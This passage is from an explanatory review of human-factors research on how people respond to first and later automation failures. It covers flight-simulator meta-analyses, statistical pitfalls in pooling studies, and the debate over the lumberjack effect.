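The groups differed both in how much the automation did and in how the same error, the wrong coordinates, appeared to them. People steering by hand received the wrong coordinates themselves, people with a guidance line saw it lead to the wrong place, and people with the autopilot watched the arm follow that line.

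### A new type of failure after ten familiar ones

People who have seen automation fail can still be unprepared for a different kind of failure. Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance on an Automated Aid*, tested this with a simulated farm vehicle. Participants had to steer around deer while doing a separate tracking task. An automated system warned them about deer, and they could see outside only while holding down the space bar.

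The 60-minute session contained eleven automation errors. In one condition, the system gave ten false alarms and then, at minute 58, missed a deer. In the other, it missed ten deer and then gave a false alarm. Sanchez called the one error that differed in kind the exception error. Only 17 of the 140 participants caught it (12.1%, exact 95% interval about 7% to 19%), whereas participants caught 54% of the other errors.

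This gap is hard to attribute to one type of error being harder than the other. Misses and false alarms were each the familiar error in one condition and the exception in the other, so with groups of equal size, any difference in difficulty largely cancels out. Sanchez also gave both errors the same consequences. Hitting an undetected deer and swerving because of a false alarm both counted as collisions, and the participant lost one acre for each.

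Participants seem to have adapted their checking to the errors they met. Those who had mostly false alarms looked outside more often when an alarm sounded, while those who had mostly misses looked outside more often when there was no alarm. Each strategy suited the familiar error but left people vulnerable to the other kind. For example, someone who had learned to distrust alarms had little reason to look for deer when no alarm sounded.

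Experience of one type of failure may protect people against that type but make them more likely to miss another. If so, comparing a first failure with a later failure of a new type could produce a first-failure effect of zero, or a negative one, even though experience helps when the same failure happens again.

Sanchez did not directly test whether people miss an exception error more often than a first failure. That would require another group, whose automation worked perfectly until minute 58 and then made a single error. The exception also always came after participants had been working for almost an hour, whereas the familiar errors came earlier, so some of the 42-point gap could be due to time on task.

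Participants had already seen the exception error once, because training included one miss and one false alarm. The experimenter had also told them that the system was very reliable but not perfect. Evidently, one example of each error was not enough to keep them alert to both types after an hour in which one was much more common.

In Bahner and colleagues' study, students who had experienced missed alarms in training were neither less nor more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis than students who had not. But both groups had experienced missed alarms in the test before the wrong diagnosis came, so this comparison cannot show how people who had never experienced a failure would have responded.

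The ten familiar errors in Sanchez's experiments were all of the same type, so they also allow a comparison of the first error with later ones. Sanchez counted how many people looked outside just before and just after each error. Checking increased notably after the first error when 30 minutes of perfect automation had preceded it, but the increase was less apparent when errors began earlier. This is partial evidence that a first error changes later checking, but it does not show that people handled the first error worse than later ones.

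Sanchez gave both groups the same number of errors, but the error rates differed because deer were present much less often than they were absent. Ten false alarms were 5.3% of the occasions without a deer, while ten misses were 16.7% of the occasions with one. Anyone comparing responses to the two types of error therefore has to decide whether to equate the number of errors or the rate.

### Why more participants do not replace more scenarios

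An experiment with one failure scenario can show how people in general respond to that scenario, but not how they respond to failures in general, however many participants it has. If a thousand drivers all face the same silent loss of steering, the experiment has still sampled only one failure.

Results from the life-support task suggest that scenarios could matter a great deal. Reichenbach and colleagues noted that the share of participants who followed an unexpected wrong diagnosis ranged from 20% to 75% across earlier studies with that task. The studies differed in training and earlier experience of failure as well as in their faults, so the range does not reflect scenarios alone. But it is much wider than the 16-point first-failure effect that Reichenbach and colleagues later found.

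Statisticians can allow for such differences by treating the scenarios in an experiment as a random sample from a larger population of possible failures, just as they treat the participants as a sample of people. Suppose the average miss rate for first failures is 50%, but the true rates for individual scenarios vary around it with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If *k* scenarios each have an equal share of *n* people, and each person meets one failure, the standard error of the estimated average is

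standard error = √(0.0225/k + 0.2275/n)

The 0.0225 is the variance between scenarios, 0.15². The 0.2275 is the remaining variance of the yes-or-no outcomes within scenarios.

| People | Scenarios | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 15.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 15.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.7 |

Adding 900 people to the single scenario barely improves the estimate. Spreading the original 100 people across ten scenarios more than halves the standard error, although only ten people experience each scenario.

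To measure the first-failure effect, the researcher should use every scenario as a first failure for some participants and a later failure for others. Differences in difficulty then cancel out, because each scenario is compared with itself. The effect of being first can still vary between scenarios, as with the 20 points for type A and 10 for type B.

If A and B are a random sample of failures, their average effect of 15 points is a very uncertain estimate of the average across all failures. Even if there were enough participants to measure both effects exactly, the usual 95% interval for that average would run from −49 to 79 points, because two failures give almost no information about how much the effect varies. With ten failures and the same average and spread, the interval would run from 10 to 20 points.

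Researchers can analyse people and scenarios together with a mixed-effects model. For yes-or-no outcomes, it has the form

log-odds of a miss = baseline + position + person + scenario + (scenario × position)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a miss to the probability of a detection. The position term is the average first-failure effect on this scale. The person and scenario terms account for some people missing more failures and some failures being harder to detect. The last term allows the first-failure effect to differ between scenarios. Leaving it out can make the average effect look more certain than it is.

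*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* applies this kind of model to a related problem. In the underlying experiment, 60 people worked with aids whose reliability could fall without warning. The experimenters varied the size of the fall, the initial reliability and whether the errors were false alarms or misses. The model estimated when people first reported a change. But each person experienced several conditions, only one of which could have contained that person's first failure.

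A set of scenarios can be called random without being representative, because experimenters tend to choose failures that are easy to program, that participants can notice in principle and that have a clear deadline. Results from ten sudden autopilot failures are weak evidence of how people would respond to a sensor that becomes slightly less accurate over a month. Jamieson and Skraaning made a broader version of this objection, arguing that automation studies based mostly on laboratory tasks and students do not support conclusions about complex work systems.

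### What counts as an automation failure?

To sample failures fairly, researchers first have to define an automation failure. Wickens uses the term broadly to include faults in software or hardware, such as a dead battery in a calculator, and cases in which the system does something that users don't expect because they understand it differently. Wickens gives the crashes of the Boeing 737 Max as an example of the second kind.

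The wrong coordinates in the robotic-arm experiment are a borderline case, because the autopilot correctly followed the wrong path. Whether this counts as an automation failure or an input failure depends on whether the coordinates are considered part of the automated system.

*Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), a response to an article by Skraaning and Jamieson, discusses how the concept of automation failure becomes less useful as the boundaries of the system expand. It recommends accepting several definitions instead of one. It also suggests that classifying failures may not directly show how to prevent them but could help people identify hazards when testing systems.

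Researchers can use any of several definitions of failure as long as they state which one they use. For example, in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026), participants used automated snowfall forecasts to decide whether to close a school, which was the right decision if at least six inches fell. Short counted only errors that would lead to the wrong decision, such as a forecast of four inches when six fall. A forecast of three inches when five fall is off by the same amount, but it would not count because the school should stay open either way.

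Short ran two experiments, with 208 and 163 participants. In one, the forecasts were wrong because weather is hard to predict, and in the other because the algorithm had miscalculated. Some participants also saw the raw data behind the forecast. The data contradicted the forecast when the algorithm had miscalculated, so an attentive participant could notice the problem. When the error came from unpredictable weather, the data matched the forecast and participants could not use them to detect it.

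A participant who follows a forecast that all the available evidence supports has not failed to supervise it. If researchers counted such cases as missed failures, the miss rate could be high for both first and later failures, and the first-failure effect could be close to zero just because nobody could detect the error. Scenarios for first-failure research should therefore include some sign of the error that a careful person could notice.

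Participants reported high trust in both of Short's experiments, and trust, dependence and accuracy all increased with reliability. Comparisons between the two causes of error need caution because Short varied the cause between experiments instead of randomly assigning it within one. The forecasts were also right only 70% or 90% of the time. If errors occurred at random, 83% of people with the 70% forecast and 41% of those with the 90% forecast would see one within five trials. Most decisions would then come after an error, so the averages reflect continued use of imperfect automation more than the response to a first failure.

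The type of an earlier error can also affect what people learn from it. Johnson (2004), in *Type of automation failure*, found that false alarms reduced trust more than misses did, and that people often underestimated an aid's reliability. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines how well people estimate an aid's reliability depending on how much of it they have seen and how conspicuous its errors are.

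The difference between first and later failures depends partly on which earlier failure the comparison group experienced. One error after five correct trials gives an observed reliability of 83%, while one error after 20 gives 95%, so the same error is stronger evidence of unreliability after a short run. Participants are also more likely to notice a conspicuous error, which makes incomplete carry-over less of a problem.

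Even which failure counts as the first can depend on how failure is defined. In Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch's experiment, some participants described the robot arm's normal movement as faulty. The robot first failed, in the narrow sense, when its display pointed to the wrong square. But if failure includes any behaviour the user does not expect, some participants had probably met their first failure earlier, at a moment the experimenters had not chosen.

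## What do pooled results from flight simulators show?

The miss rates of 48% and 29% in the earlier power calculations come from a NASA-funded team that pooled flight-simulator studies. The team published its results in 2009, in papers including those by Hooey and colleagues and Wickens and colleagues. *Identification of Pilot Performance Parameters for Human Performance Models of Off-Nominal Events* (Gore, Hooey and colleagues, 2010) gives the fullest account, with the raw counts behind the percentages.

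The team searched journals, conference proceedings and NASA's archive of technical reports, and found more than 80 studies in which pilots faced off-nominal events. They kept a study only if the pilots had received no training or hint about the event and met it once or very rarely. The event also needed a clear start, such as a warning light coming on, and a measurable response, such as a button press or a glance. Gore and colleagues acknowledged that these rules left out events that develop slowly or show conflicting signs. The rules therefore exclude some automation failures, such as an autopilot that drifts gradually off course.

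The papers give different numbers of studies. Thirty-four met the criteria, and Hooey and colleagues used the 26 that reported miss rates. The journal article by Wickens and colleagues mentions 25, the ones they could classify by features such as the event's location. Both papers report the same miss rates by phase of flight and the same test result, so the two analyses probably used the same data but counted one study differently. *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions*, a conference paper by Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), gives the number that met the criteria as 35. The list that Gore and colleagues published is numbered up to 35 but has no number 32, which may explain the discrepancy.

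The 25 studies came from 18 publications, one of which supplied four. Some studies therefore probably shared a simulator and much of their procedure.

### First events and later events

The team combined the studies by adding up all the misses and dividing by the total number of events. If pilots missed one of five events in one study and 30 of 50 in another, the pooled miss rate is 31 out of 55, or 56%. A simple average of the two rates, 20% and 60%, would be 40%, but it would give the five events as much weight as the 50.

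The team then compared the first off-nominal event a pilot met in a study with all later ones:

| Location of event | First events missed | Later events missed | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the window | 80 of 161 (50%) | 92 of 406 (23%) | 27 |
| In the cockpit | 14 of 34 (41%) | 89 of 219 (41%) | less than 1 |
| Total | 94 of 195 (48%) | 181 of 625 (29%) | 19 |

They tested the differences with a chi-square test, which compares the observed counts with those expected if both groups had the same miss rate. Pilots missed 275 of the 820 events, or 33.5%. At that rate, they would have missed about 65 of the 195 first events, but they missed 94. If the test's assumptions hold, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a million.

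Hooey and colleagues described the 19-point difference as the benefit of forewarning and suggested that training should remind pilots of possible events. But the pilots in the "later" group had experienced an event, not just heard a warning. In Bahner and colleagues' life-support study, a warning alone was not a substitute for experiencing failures.

### Why was there no difference in the cockpit?

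Hooey and colleagues suggested that pilots bring expectations from real flying into the simulator. In real flights, they meet unexpected events on their instruments much more often than outside the window. The first cockpit event in a simulator may therefore not surprise them much, whereas an aircraft on the runway does.

This explanation is plausible, and it fits the general problem that participants may expect the first failure in an experiment. However, it does not explain why pilots missed 41% of later cockpit events but only 23% of later outside events, since pilots who expect cockpit events should notice them fairly often. The cockpit events may have been harder to see, or pilots may have spent more time looking outside, as the US aviation authority recommends. No one measured what these pilots expected, so the data cannot confirm the explanation.

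Wickens and colleagues are more cautious in their journal article. They found it "somewhat surprising" that there was no first-failure effect in the cockpit, and inferred that the studies of first and later events also differed in other ways, which could have cancelled out an effect.

There may also have been an effect in the cockpit that the data were too sparse to detect, since only 34 of the first events occurred there. The approximate 95% interval for the cockpit difference runs from −17 to 18 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a first-event effect almost as large as the overall 19 points. The data still suggest that the effect is smaller in the cockpit than outside, since the two differences are 27 points apart, with a rough interval of 7 to 46. Both intervals assume that the events are independent.

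### How much do these events say about automation?

Most of the events were not automation failures. They included aircraft or radio towers in the flight path, runway incursions (an aircraft or vehicle on a runway where it should not be), warning lights and severe weather alerts. Of the 938 events that Gore and colleagues classified by location, 677 were outside the window. The 34 selected studies include work on autopilot malfunctions. That work is not among the 25 studies listed with classified miss rates, but a study of automation bias is.

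The pooled rates show how people respond to surprising events in general, and they apply to automation failures only if the same processes are involved. A pilot who overlooks a truck on the runway, for example, has not necessarily relied too much on automation. Automation failures also tend to show up on the instruments, so the cockpit row is probably more relevant, but it contains little data and no sign of an effect.

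Another group of events was closer to wrong advice from an automated aid. In four studies, pilots received erroneous clearances, which are instructions from air traffic control, by voice or as text on a screen. They missed 289 of 446 errors, or 65%. The cockpit row contains only 103 misses, so it can't include all of these errors. The miss rate for cockpit events therefore depends heavily on which events researchers include.

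Gore and colleagues made one direct comparison involving automation. In two studies with 72 observations, pilots took 7.65 seconds to respond to an event that an automated detection aid had failed to announce, and 5.05 seconds when they had no aid. With only two studies, the difference was far from significant (p = .71). Like other comparisons with unaided work, this one can't show whether a first failure affects people differently from later ones.

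### How adding counts can create an effect

Adding counts can produce a difference between first and later events that exists in none of the studies. Suppose that pilots in study A have a difficult display, and those in study B an easy one:

| | First events missed | Later events missed |
|---|---|---|
| Study A | 22 of 40 (55%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Study B | 2 of 8 (25%) | 45 of 180 (25%) |
| Total | 24 of 48 (50%) | 56 of 200 (28%) |

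In each study, pilots miss first and later events equally often. But the pooled miss rates differ by 22 percentage points, and a chi-square test gives p = .003. This happens because 40 of the 48 first events come from the difficult study, while 180 of the 200 later events come from the easy one. Comparing first with later events therefore mostly compares the difficult study with the easy one. Recruiting ten times as many pilots in the same proportions would leave the difference at 22 points and make the p-value even smaller.

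This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups hides, reverses or changes the size of a relationship within them. Altman and Deeks (2002), in *Meta-analysis, Simpson's paradox, and the number needed to treat*, found it in trials of nicotine gum. In two of the trials, the gum raised the share of people who quit smoking by six percentage points, but adding the counts gave an increase of only three points. Across all 51 trials, adding the counts overstated the increase, giving eight points instead of six. They accepted adding counts for simple description but not for substantive analysis.

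The standard alternative has two stages, as Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, explain. The analyst first calculates the effect within each study and then takes a weighted average:

pooled effect = (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here d₁ is the difference between first and later events in the first study, and w₁ is that study's weight. More precise studies get larger weights. In the example, both differences are zero, so the pooled effect is zero whatever the weights.

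In medicine, adding up counts across trials seldom reverses the result. Rücker and Schumacher (2008) checked 157 meta-analyses in *Simpson's paradox visualized* and found that adding the counts changed the direction of the effect in nine, none of which had a significant effect to begin with. They concluded that a reversal requires a strong imbalance between the groups within trials. Most clinical trials assign about half of their patients to each treatment, which makes a reversal less likely.

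Only a few of the flight-simulator studies supplied both first and later events, according to the list in the journal article by Wickens and colleagues. Most supplied one or the other, so they have no within-study difference to average. The team would have had to discard most of their data to use the two-stage method. Their comparison therefore depends largely on the assumption that studies of first events and studies of later events were otherwise alike, but the studies could have differed in the pilots' experience, the visibility of the event or the time allowed for a response.

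Adding counts can also hide part of an effect. Pilots missed more events in the cockpit overall, and 35% of the later events were there, compared with 17% of the first ones. This raised the miss rate for later events and reduced the total difference to 19 percentage points. A weighted average of the differences at the two locations, calculated by the Mantel–Haenszel method that Deeks and colleagues recommend for sparse data, is about 22 points.

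### The highway-in-the-sky display

The team itself identified a more serious imbalance. A highway-in-the-sky display shows the planned flight path as a tunnel or road in perspective for the pilot to follow. In all ten studies in this analysis that used one, the display was on the instrument panel, so it drew the pilot's eyes down and away from the window. When the first event was outside, pilots with the display missed it 55% of the time (50 of 91), compared with 33% (19 of 58) for pilots without it.

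Wickens and colleagues acknowledge in their journal article that studies of first events used this display more often, which may have raised the 50% miss rate for first outside events. Pilots had the display for 91 of the 149 first outside events in this comparison (61%), but for only 68 of the 504 other outside events (13%).

Comparing only flights without the display removes this imbalance. Pilots on these flights missed 111 of 494 outside events. Subtracting the 19 misses in 58 first events (33%) leaves 92 misses in 436 other events (21%). The difference in miss rates is about 12 percentage points, less than half of the 27 points in the full comparison, with an approximate 95% interval from −1 to 24 points. The calculation is rough because the 436 events probably include some that the team did not classify as first or later.

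The conference paper gives a miss rate of 26%, not 33%, for first outside events without the display, which would leave a difference of only about five points. The 33% figure is more credible because Gore and colleagues report the counts behind it, but either figure suggests that the display accounts for much of the apparent first-event effect.

Results for the head-up display, which projects flight information onto a transparent screen in front of the window, support the same conclusion. With this display, pilots missed 37% of first events and 40% of later ones, compared with 48% of first events and 28% of later ones without it. The first-event effect thus appeared only in flights without a head-up display, which also included nearly all use of the highway display. Only 51 first events occurred with a head-up display, so a moderate effect in flights with one cannot be ruled out.

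### Several events from one pilot

The chi-square test assumes that observations are independent, but in some studies the same pilot met several events. When a study did not report the first event separately, Gore and colleagues divided missed events by total events, so one inattentive pilot could contribute several misses. If such totals went into the "later" group, that group also included some first events, which would make the measured difference smaller.

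Pseudoreplication means treating repeated observations as independent (Lazic, 2010, *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*). *Violating the normality assumption may be the lesser of two evils* illustrates how misleading this can be with a butterfly that lands on one kind of plant and lays 50 eggs, then lands on another kind and lays 50 more. Counting eggs suggests that its preference for the first plant lies between 40% and 60%, whereas counting its two landings gives a range from 1% to 99%.

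The damage depends on how similar the repeated observations are. If each person supplies m observations with a correlation of r between them, then

effective number of observations = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where n is the number of observations. Suppose that each pilot in the "later" group met five events and that r was 0.3. The 625 events would then carry as much information as about 284 independent ones. But the approximate 95% interval for the 19-point difference would widen only from 11–27 points to 10–28. Repetition matters little here because most of the uncertainty comes from the 195 first events, and a pilot can supply only one of those per study.

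The similarity between pilots in the same study, who faced the same event with the same equipment, matters more. Suppose that 12 equally large studies supplied the first events, nine supplied the later ones, and results within a study had a correlation of 0.1, which means that true miss rates vary between studies with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. The 195 first events would then count as about 77 independent observations, and the 625 later ones as about 80. The interval would run from about 4 to 34 percentage points, which is almost twice as wide but still above zero.

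The team originally treated each study's miss rate as one observation, which would have allowed for these differences between studies. They abandoned this analysis because it gave a study of four pilots as much weight as a large one, and because some comparisons had only one or two studies on one side. Adding the counts across studies increased the sample size and, as they noted, the statistical power. But some of the extra power came from ignoring that pilots in the same study resemble one another.

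### The significance threshold and conflicting figures

The team's lenient significance threshold of .10 did not affect the main result, because the difference between first and later events would pass a much stricter one. The threshold matters more for the smaller comparisons. Gore and colleagues reported more than 30 chi-square tests, and if no real effects existed, 30 tests would produce about three significant results at this threshold. The finding that a map of the cleared route helped pilots notice inappropriate clearances (p = .06) is significant only at the lenient threshold.

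The papers also report the same chi-square value for two different comparisons. Hooey and colleagues give 24.70 for the overall difference between 48% and 29%. Wickens and colleagues, in their journal article, give 24.7 for outside events only, with miss rates of 50% and 23%. Recalculating from the counts gives 24.70 for the overall difference and 39.86 for outside events, so Wickens and colleagues appear to have copied the wrong value. The error does not weaken the finding, because the correct value for outside events is larger.

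Other inconsistencies are harder to explain. The conference paper reports that pilots missed 55% of events outside the window and 19% of those on the instrument panel, but its conclusion describes an advantage for events in the forward view. The other papers report that pilots missed 29% of events outside and 39% of those in the cockpit. The conference paper also says the team took care to avoid major confounds, whereas the journal article describes the confound with the highway display.

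Gore and colleagues suggest a formula for computer models that subtracts 12 percentage points from the miss rate when an event is truly surprising, but by their own counts it should add 19. The raw counts are therefore a better starting point than the summaries for anyone using these results.

### The case for pooling

Despite these problems, the team had good reason to combine the studies, since single experiments were too small to show much about first events. In *Cognitive issues in head-up displays*, a 1980 experiment among those pooled, eight airline pilots flew 31 approaches each. Those 248 approaches could include at most eight first encounters with an unexpected obstacle on the runway. Iani and Wickens (2004) tested 40 pilots in *Factors Affecting Task Management in Aviation*, but comparing two displays with that many pilots would still leave only 20 per group.

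With 195 first events, the 95% interval for the 48% miss rate is about 41% to 55%, if the observations are independent. For the eight pilots in the departure study, the interval was 16% to 84%. Pooling also covers many scenarios, unlike one large experiment with a single runway obstacle. The pooled result is good evidence that pilots in simulators often miss surprising events that are plainly visible. The evidence that pilots are more likely to miss an event because it comes first is much weaker, because it comes from comparing different studies.

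Three studies avoided this problem by measuring pilots' response times to both first and later events. Pilots took an average of 2.62 seconds to detect the first event and 1.50 seconds to detect later ones. Each study contributed to both averages, so differences between the studies' displays cannot explain the gap. However, the gap was not significant (p = .25), as Gore and colleagues counted each of the three studies as one observation. The pilots had also had more practice by the later events, so their faster responses do not necessarily mean that they had learned to expect a surprise.

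## What do meta-analyses of automation reliability and degree of automation add?

The 2009 flight-simulator analysis is only indirect evidence about automation failures, because most of its events were of other kinds. Other researchers have pooled experiments on imperfect automation itself, asking whether unreliable automation hurts performance on average, or whether failures hurt it more when the automation does more of the task. Both questions differ from whether people handle the first failure worse than later ones.

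An invented example shows that these questions can have different answers. People working without an aid miss 25% of critical events. A simple aid and an advanced one each handle 90% of events correctly, and people miss none of those. When the aid fails, people miss 40% of events with the simple aid and 60% with the advanced one, whether it is the first failure or the tenth. Overall, they miss 4% of events with the simple aid and 6% with the advanced one, so both aids help on average. The higher degree of automation raises the miss rate during failures by 20 percentage points, but the first-failure effect is zero because the miss rate is the same for every failure.

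### How reliable must an alert be?

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon pooled 16 studies to find out how reliable an automated aid must be before people do better with it than without it. Reliability here is the share of occasions on which the aid is right, including when it correctly stays silent. They scored each of 35 comparisons +1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if significantly worse and 0 if the difference was not significant. A few comparisons between several levels of reliability scored +2 or −2. The regression line through these scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% interval from 63% to 77%.

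Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the exercise for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which was considering whether to show controllers more of the output of a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft. They replaced the scores with an effect size, Cohen's d:

d = (mean with the aid − mean without it) / standard deviation

Their data include a study of aircraft conflict detection in which an aid improved performance by 1.06 standard deviations, but the result was not significant. In an artificial detection task, an aid improved performance by only 0.43 standard deviations, and the result was significant. Scoring by significance would give the larger effect a 0 and the smaller one a +1.

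Rein and colleagues fitted a line to 34 comparisons from 12 studies, d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64, which crosses zero at 65% reliability. This is close to the earlier estimate of 70%, but the 95% interval runs from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found any harm from automation, and the crossing point could not be estimated without them. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks.

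Even the wide interval may be too narrow, because the researchers calculated it by repeatedly drawing random samples from the 34 comparisons, which treats them as independent. Ten of the comparisons came from the two studies that found harm, and results from the same study tend to be similar. The results for false alarms were even more fragile. Aids with more false alarms seemed to help less (r = −.41), but the correlation became +.42 after the researchers removed four influential comparisons.

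Neither analysis can detect a first-failure effect. Both included only studies in which participants had experienced errors in training or knew that the automation was imperfect, which excludes the most surprising first failures. Averaging over trials would hide the effect anyway. An aid that is right 70% of the time makes about 30 errors in 100 trials. If people are 19 percentage points more likely to miss the first error because it is the first, the average miss rate over all 30 rises by about 0.6 points.

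Wickens and Dixon had included Molloy and Parasuraman's single-failure experiment, but Rein and colleagues dropped it because its baseline was not comparable enough with its automated conditions.

### Following the aid and checking it

A more recent synthesis, Schuler's (2024) University of Michigan dissertation *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, measured how people used an aid instead of how well they performed. It combined 22 studies in which people did at least two tasks at once with an imperfect aid. Where the studies allowed it, Schuler separated people who followed the aid blindly from people who first checked it against other information.

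For every ten-point increase in the share of alarms that were correct, people's blind compliance with alarms rose by about 7 points and their checking fell by about 5. When the aid was silent, the corresponding changes were about 9 points each. The figures for checking are less certain because they come from only three studies for alarms and two for silence.

Many studies recorded only whether people agreed with the aid, and Schuler explains why that measure is hard to interpret. A person who always answers correctly without using the aid will agree with a 70% reliable aid 70% of the time and with a 90% reliable one 90% of the time. Agreement rises by 20 percentage points, although the person never depended on the aid.

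Schuler did not code the order of failures. The analysis pools each person's behaviour over a whole experiment, although Schuler notes that people probably change their behaviour as they gain experience with an aid. A synthesis of this kind can show that people check a poor aid more than a good one, but not whether they start checking after the first error or only after the fifth.

### Does more automation make failures costlier?

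Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) examined the degree of automation, meaning how much of a task the automation does. A medical system, for example, might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or deliver it with an automatic pump. The degree of automation rises when a system takes over later steps or does more within a step.

They hypothesized that more automation improves routine performance but makes failures more damaging. They called this the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. They found 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by performance, then used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed. Tau is +1 if more automation always goes with better performance and −1 if it always goes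 with worse performance.

Conditions received different performance ranks only if they differed significantly. In an experiment with three degrees of automation, people might do significantly worse with the highest degree than with the other two, which do not differ significantly. Two of the three pairs of conditions then support the hypothesis and one is a tie. With the standard correction for ties, tau is −2/√(3 × 2), or −.82.

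For routine performance, the average tau across 16 experiments was .51, so people generally did better with more automation while it worked. Nine experiments had data on performance after the automation failed completely and people had to resume the task by hand. Their average tau was −.34 (p = .031), so people generally did worse after the failure if they had had more automation, as hypothesized.

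The p-value comes from a one-tailed test, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. This is defensible because Onnasch and colleagues had predicted the direction, but a two-tailed test on the same nine values gives p = .06 and a 95% interval from about −.7 to .02. Five of the nine correlations were negative, three were zero or almost zero, and one was positive (.33). The test weighted all nine equally, regardless of sample size.

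The nine experiments also leave out some of the failures that matter most in first-failure research. Onnasch and colleagues counted following wrong advice, or missing an event that the aid failed to announce, as a sign of poor situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what is going on. Accepting a wrong diagnosis, the critical error in the life-support studies, therefore counts as a measure of situation awareness and not of performance after a breakdown. The average tau for situation awareness was −.29 across 11 experiments (one-tailed p = .049).

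They did not code whether a failure was a participant's first. They looked for experiments that included a failure in training, which would have allowed a related comparison, but none of the 18 did.

### The −.90 comes from two experiments

Six experiments compared automation that analyses information with automation that also chooses an action. For these, Onnasch and colleagues reported an average tau of −.90 for performance after a breakdown, and recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions if such breakdowns are a serious concern.

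Their table of individual results shows that only two of the six experiments had data on performance after a breakdown. The correlations are −.82 and −1, which average −.91. One comes from the paper by Manzey and colleagues, and the other from a 2011 paper by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey. Both come from one team, which included two of the four researchers who carried out the meta-analysis.

Much of the overall result also comes from these two experiments. The average tau for the other seven is −.17, with a one-tailed p-value of about .14. The recommendation may still be right, since people who no longer choose actions could plausibly lose track of the system, but two experiments from one team are weak evidence for a general design rule.

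### What happens when researchers code by significance

Coding a non-significant difference as a tie treats an experiment that was too small to detect a difference like one in which the conditions were truly equivalent. In an experiment with two conditions and a real effect in the predicted direction, tau is −1 if the result is significant and 0 otherwise. The expected value of tau is therefore the negative of the experiment's statistical power, ignoring the rare significant result in the wrong direction.

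In the earlier example with miss rates of 48% and 29%, power was 29% with 25 people per group and 80% with 99. A set of small experiments would give an average tau of about −.29 and a set of large ones about −.80, even though the effect is the same. An average of −.34 could mean that the effect is present in every task but researchers usually tested too few people to detect it, or that it is present in a third of tasks and researchers always detected it.

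Significant results lose information too. An experiment receives the same −1 whether more automation raises the miss rate by 15 points or by 50. A designer therefore can't use the average tau to estimate how much worse people will cope when the more automated system fails.

Onnasch and colleagues had practical reasons for this method. The original papers rarely reported effect sizes, so requiring them would have eliminated many of the 18 experiments. Effect sizes calculated from a test across several conditions would also have ignored the order of the conditions, which the analysis was meant to examine. They acknowledged that they had few experiments, that ranks can't show whether the trade-off is linear, and that their coarse coding might have made them underestimate trends. They still described the lumberjack effect as fairly conclusively confirmed, which is too strong for the data on failures.

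### The dispute over realistic settings

Students were the participants in all but four of the 18 experiments, and only three used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning had already argued in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that design guidance relied on a model of questionable predictive value. They then tested the model with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they reported that situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the model predicted. They found no effect on workload or on how well crews handled failures, and advised practitioners to be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

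Three of the four researchers behind the meta-analysis, including Wickens and Onnasch, responded with Angelia Sebok in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They argued that the experiment had not tested their hypothesis, because the automation never failed. The experiment varied the degree of automation in a computerised system that helped crews follow test procedures, but the failure occurred in a valve in the plant's pressure relief system. Help with procedures might well make a broken valve easier to manage, whereas the hypothesis concerns what happens when the help itself disappears or misleads.

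They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, which asked crews how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and performance during failures. The crews also reported more problems with being "out of the loop" as automation increased, and Wickens and colleagues thought this result deserved more weight.

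Their remaining objection was low statistical power, since each condition had eight crews. If each crew supplied one score under each of two degrees of automation, the experiment would have had 80% power only to detect a difference larger than one standard deviation of the crews' difference scores. Low power could explain why the experiment found no effect on failure handling. It less convincingly explains the result on situation awareness, which was significant in the wrong direction, so the disagreement about that result is about whether the measure was valid.

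In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five criticisms and kept their sceptical conclusion. They saw no logical reason to dismiss null results as uninformative, particularly as they suspected that lumberjack effects outside the laboratory are trivially small. Skraaning and Jamieson's *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) takes up the broader question raised by the broken valve. It argues that researchers have been unclear about which failures can test predictions of lumberjack effects, and uses three aviation events to challenge an overly narrow definition of automation failure.

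The objection about the valve seems the most damaging. If valves had broken in an experiment with the life-support task but the aid had never been wrong, that experiment could not have measured reliance on the aid either. But showing that a test was unsuitable does not supply the missing evidence, and Wickens and colleagues accepted that the effect's relevance to complex work is still an open question.

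Both sides also treat null results in ways that conflict with some of their other arguments. Wickens and colleagues rightly objected to reading eight crews' non-significant result as evidence of no effect, yet the same result would have counted as a tie in the 2014 meta-analysis. Counting null results as ties usually works against their hypothesis, so it does not suggest bias in its favour. Jamieson and Skraaning need larger samples if they suspect that the effects are trivially small, because an experiment with eight crews cannot distinguish a trivial effect from a moderate one.

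The dispute settles little about the first-failure effect. The crews met several failures in a session, and the published comparisons are between degrees of automation. Even a perfect replication of the lumberjack effect in a control room would not show whether crews handle the first failure worse than the next.

### Studies and comparisons that nobody publishes

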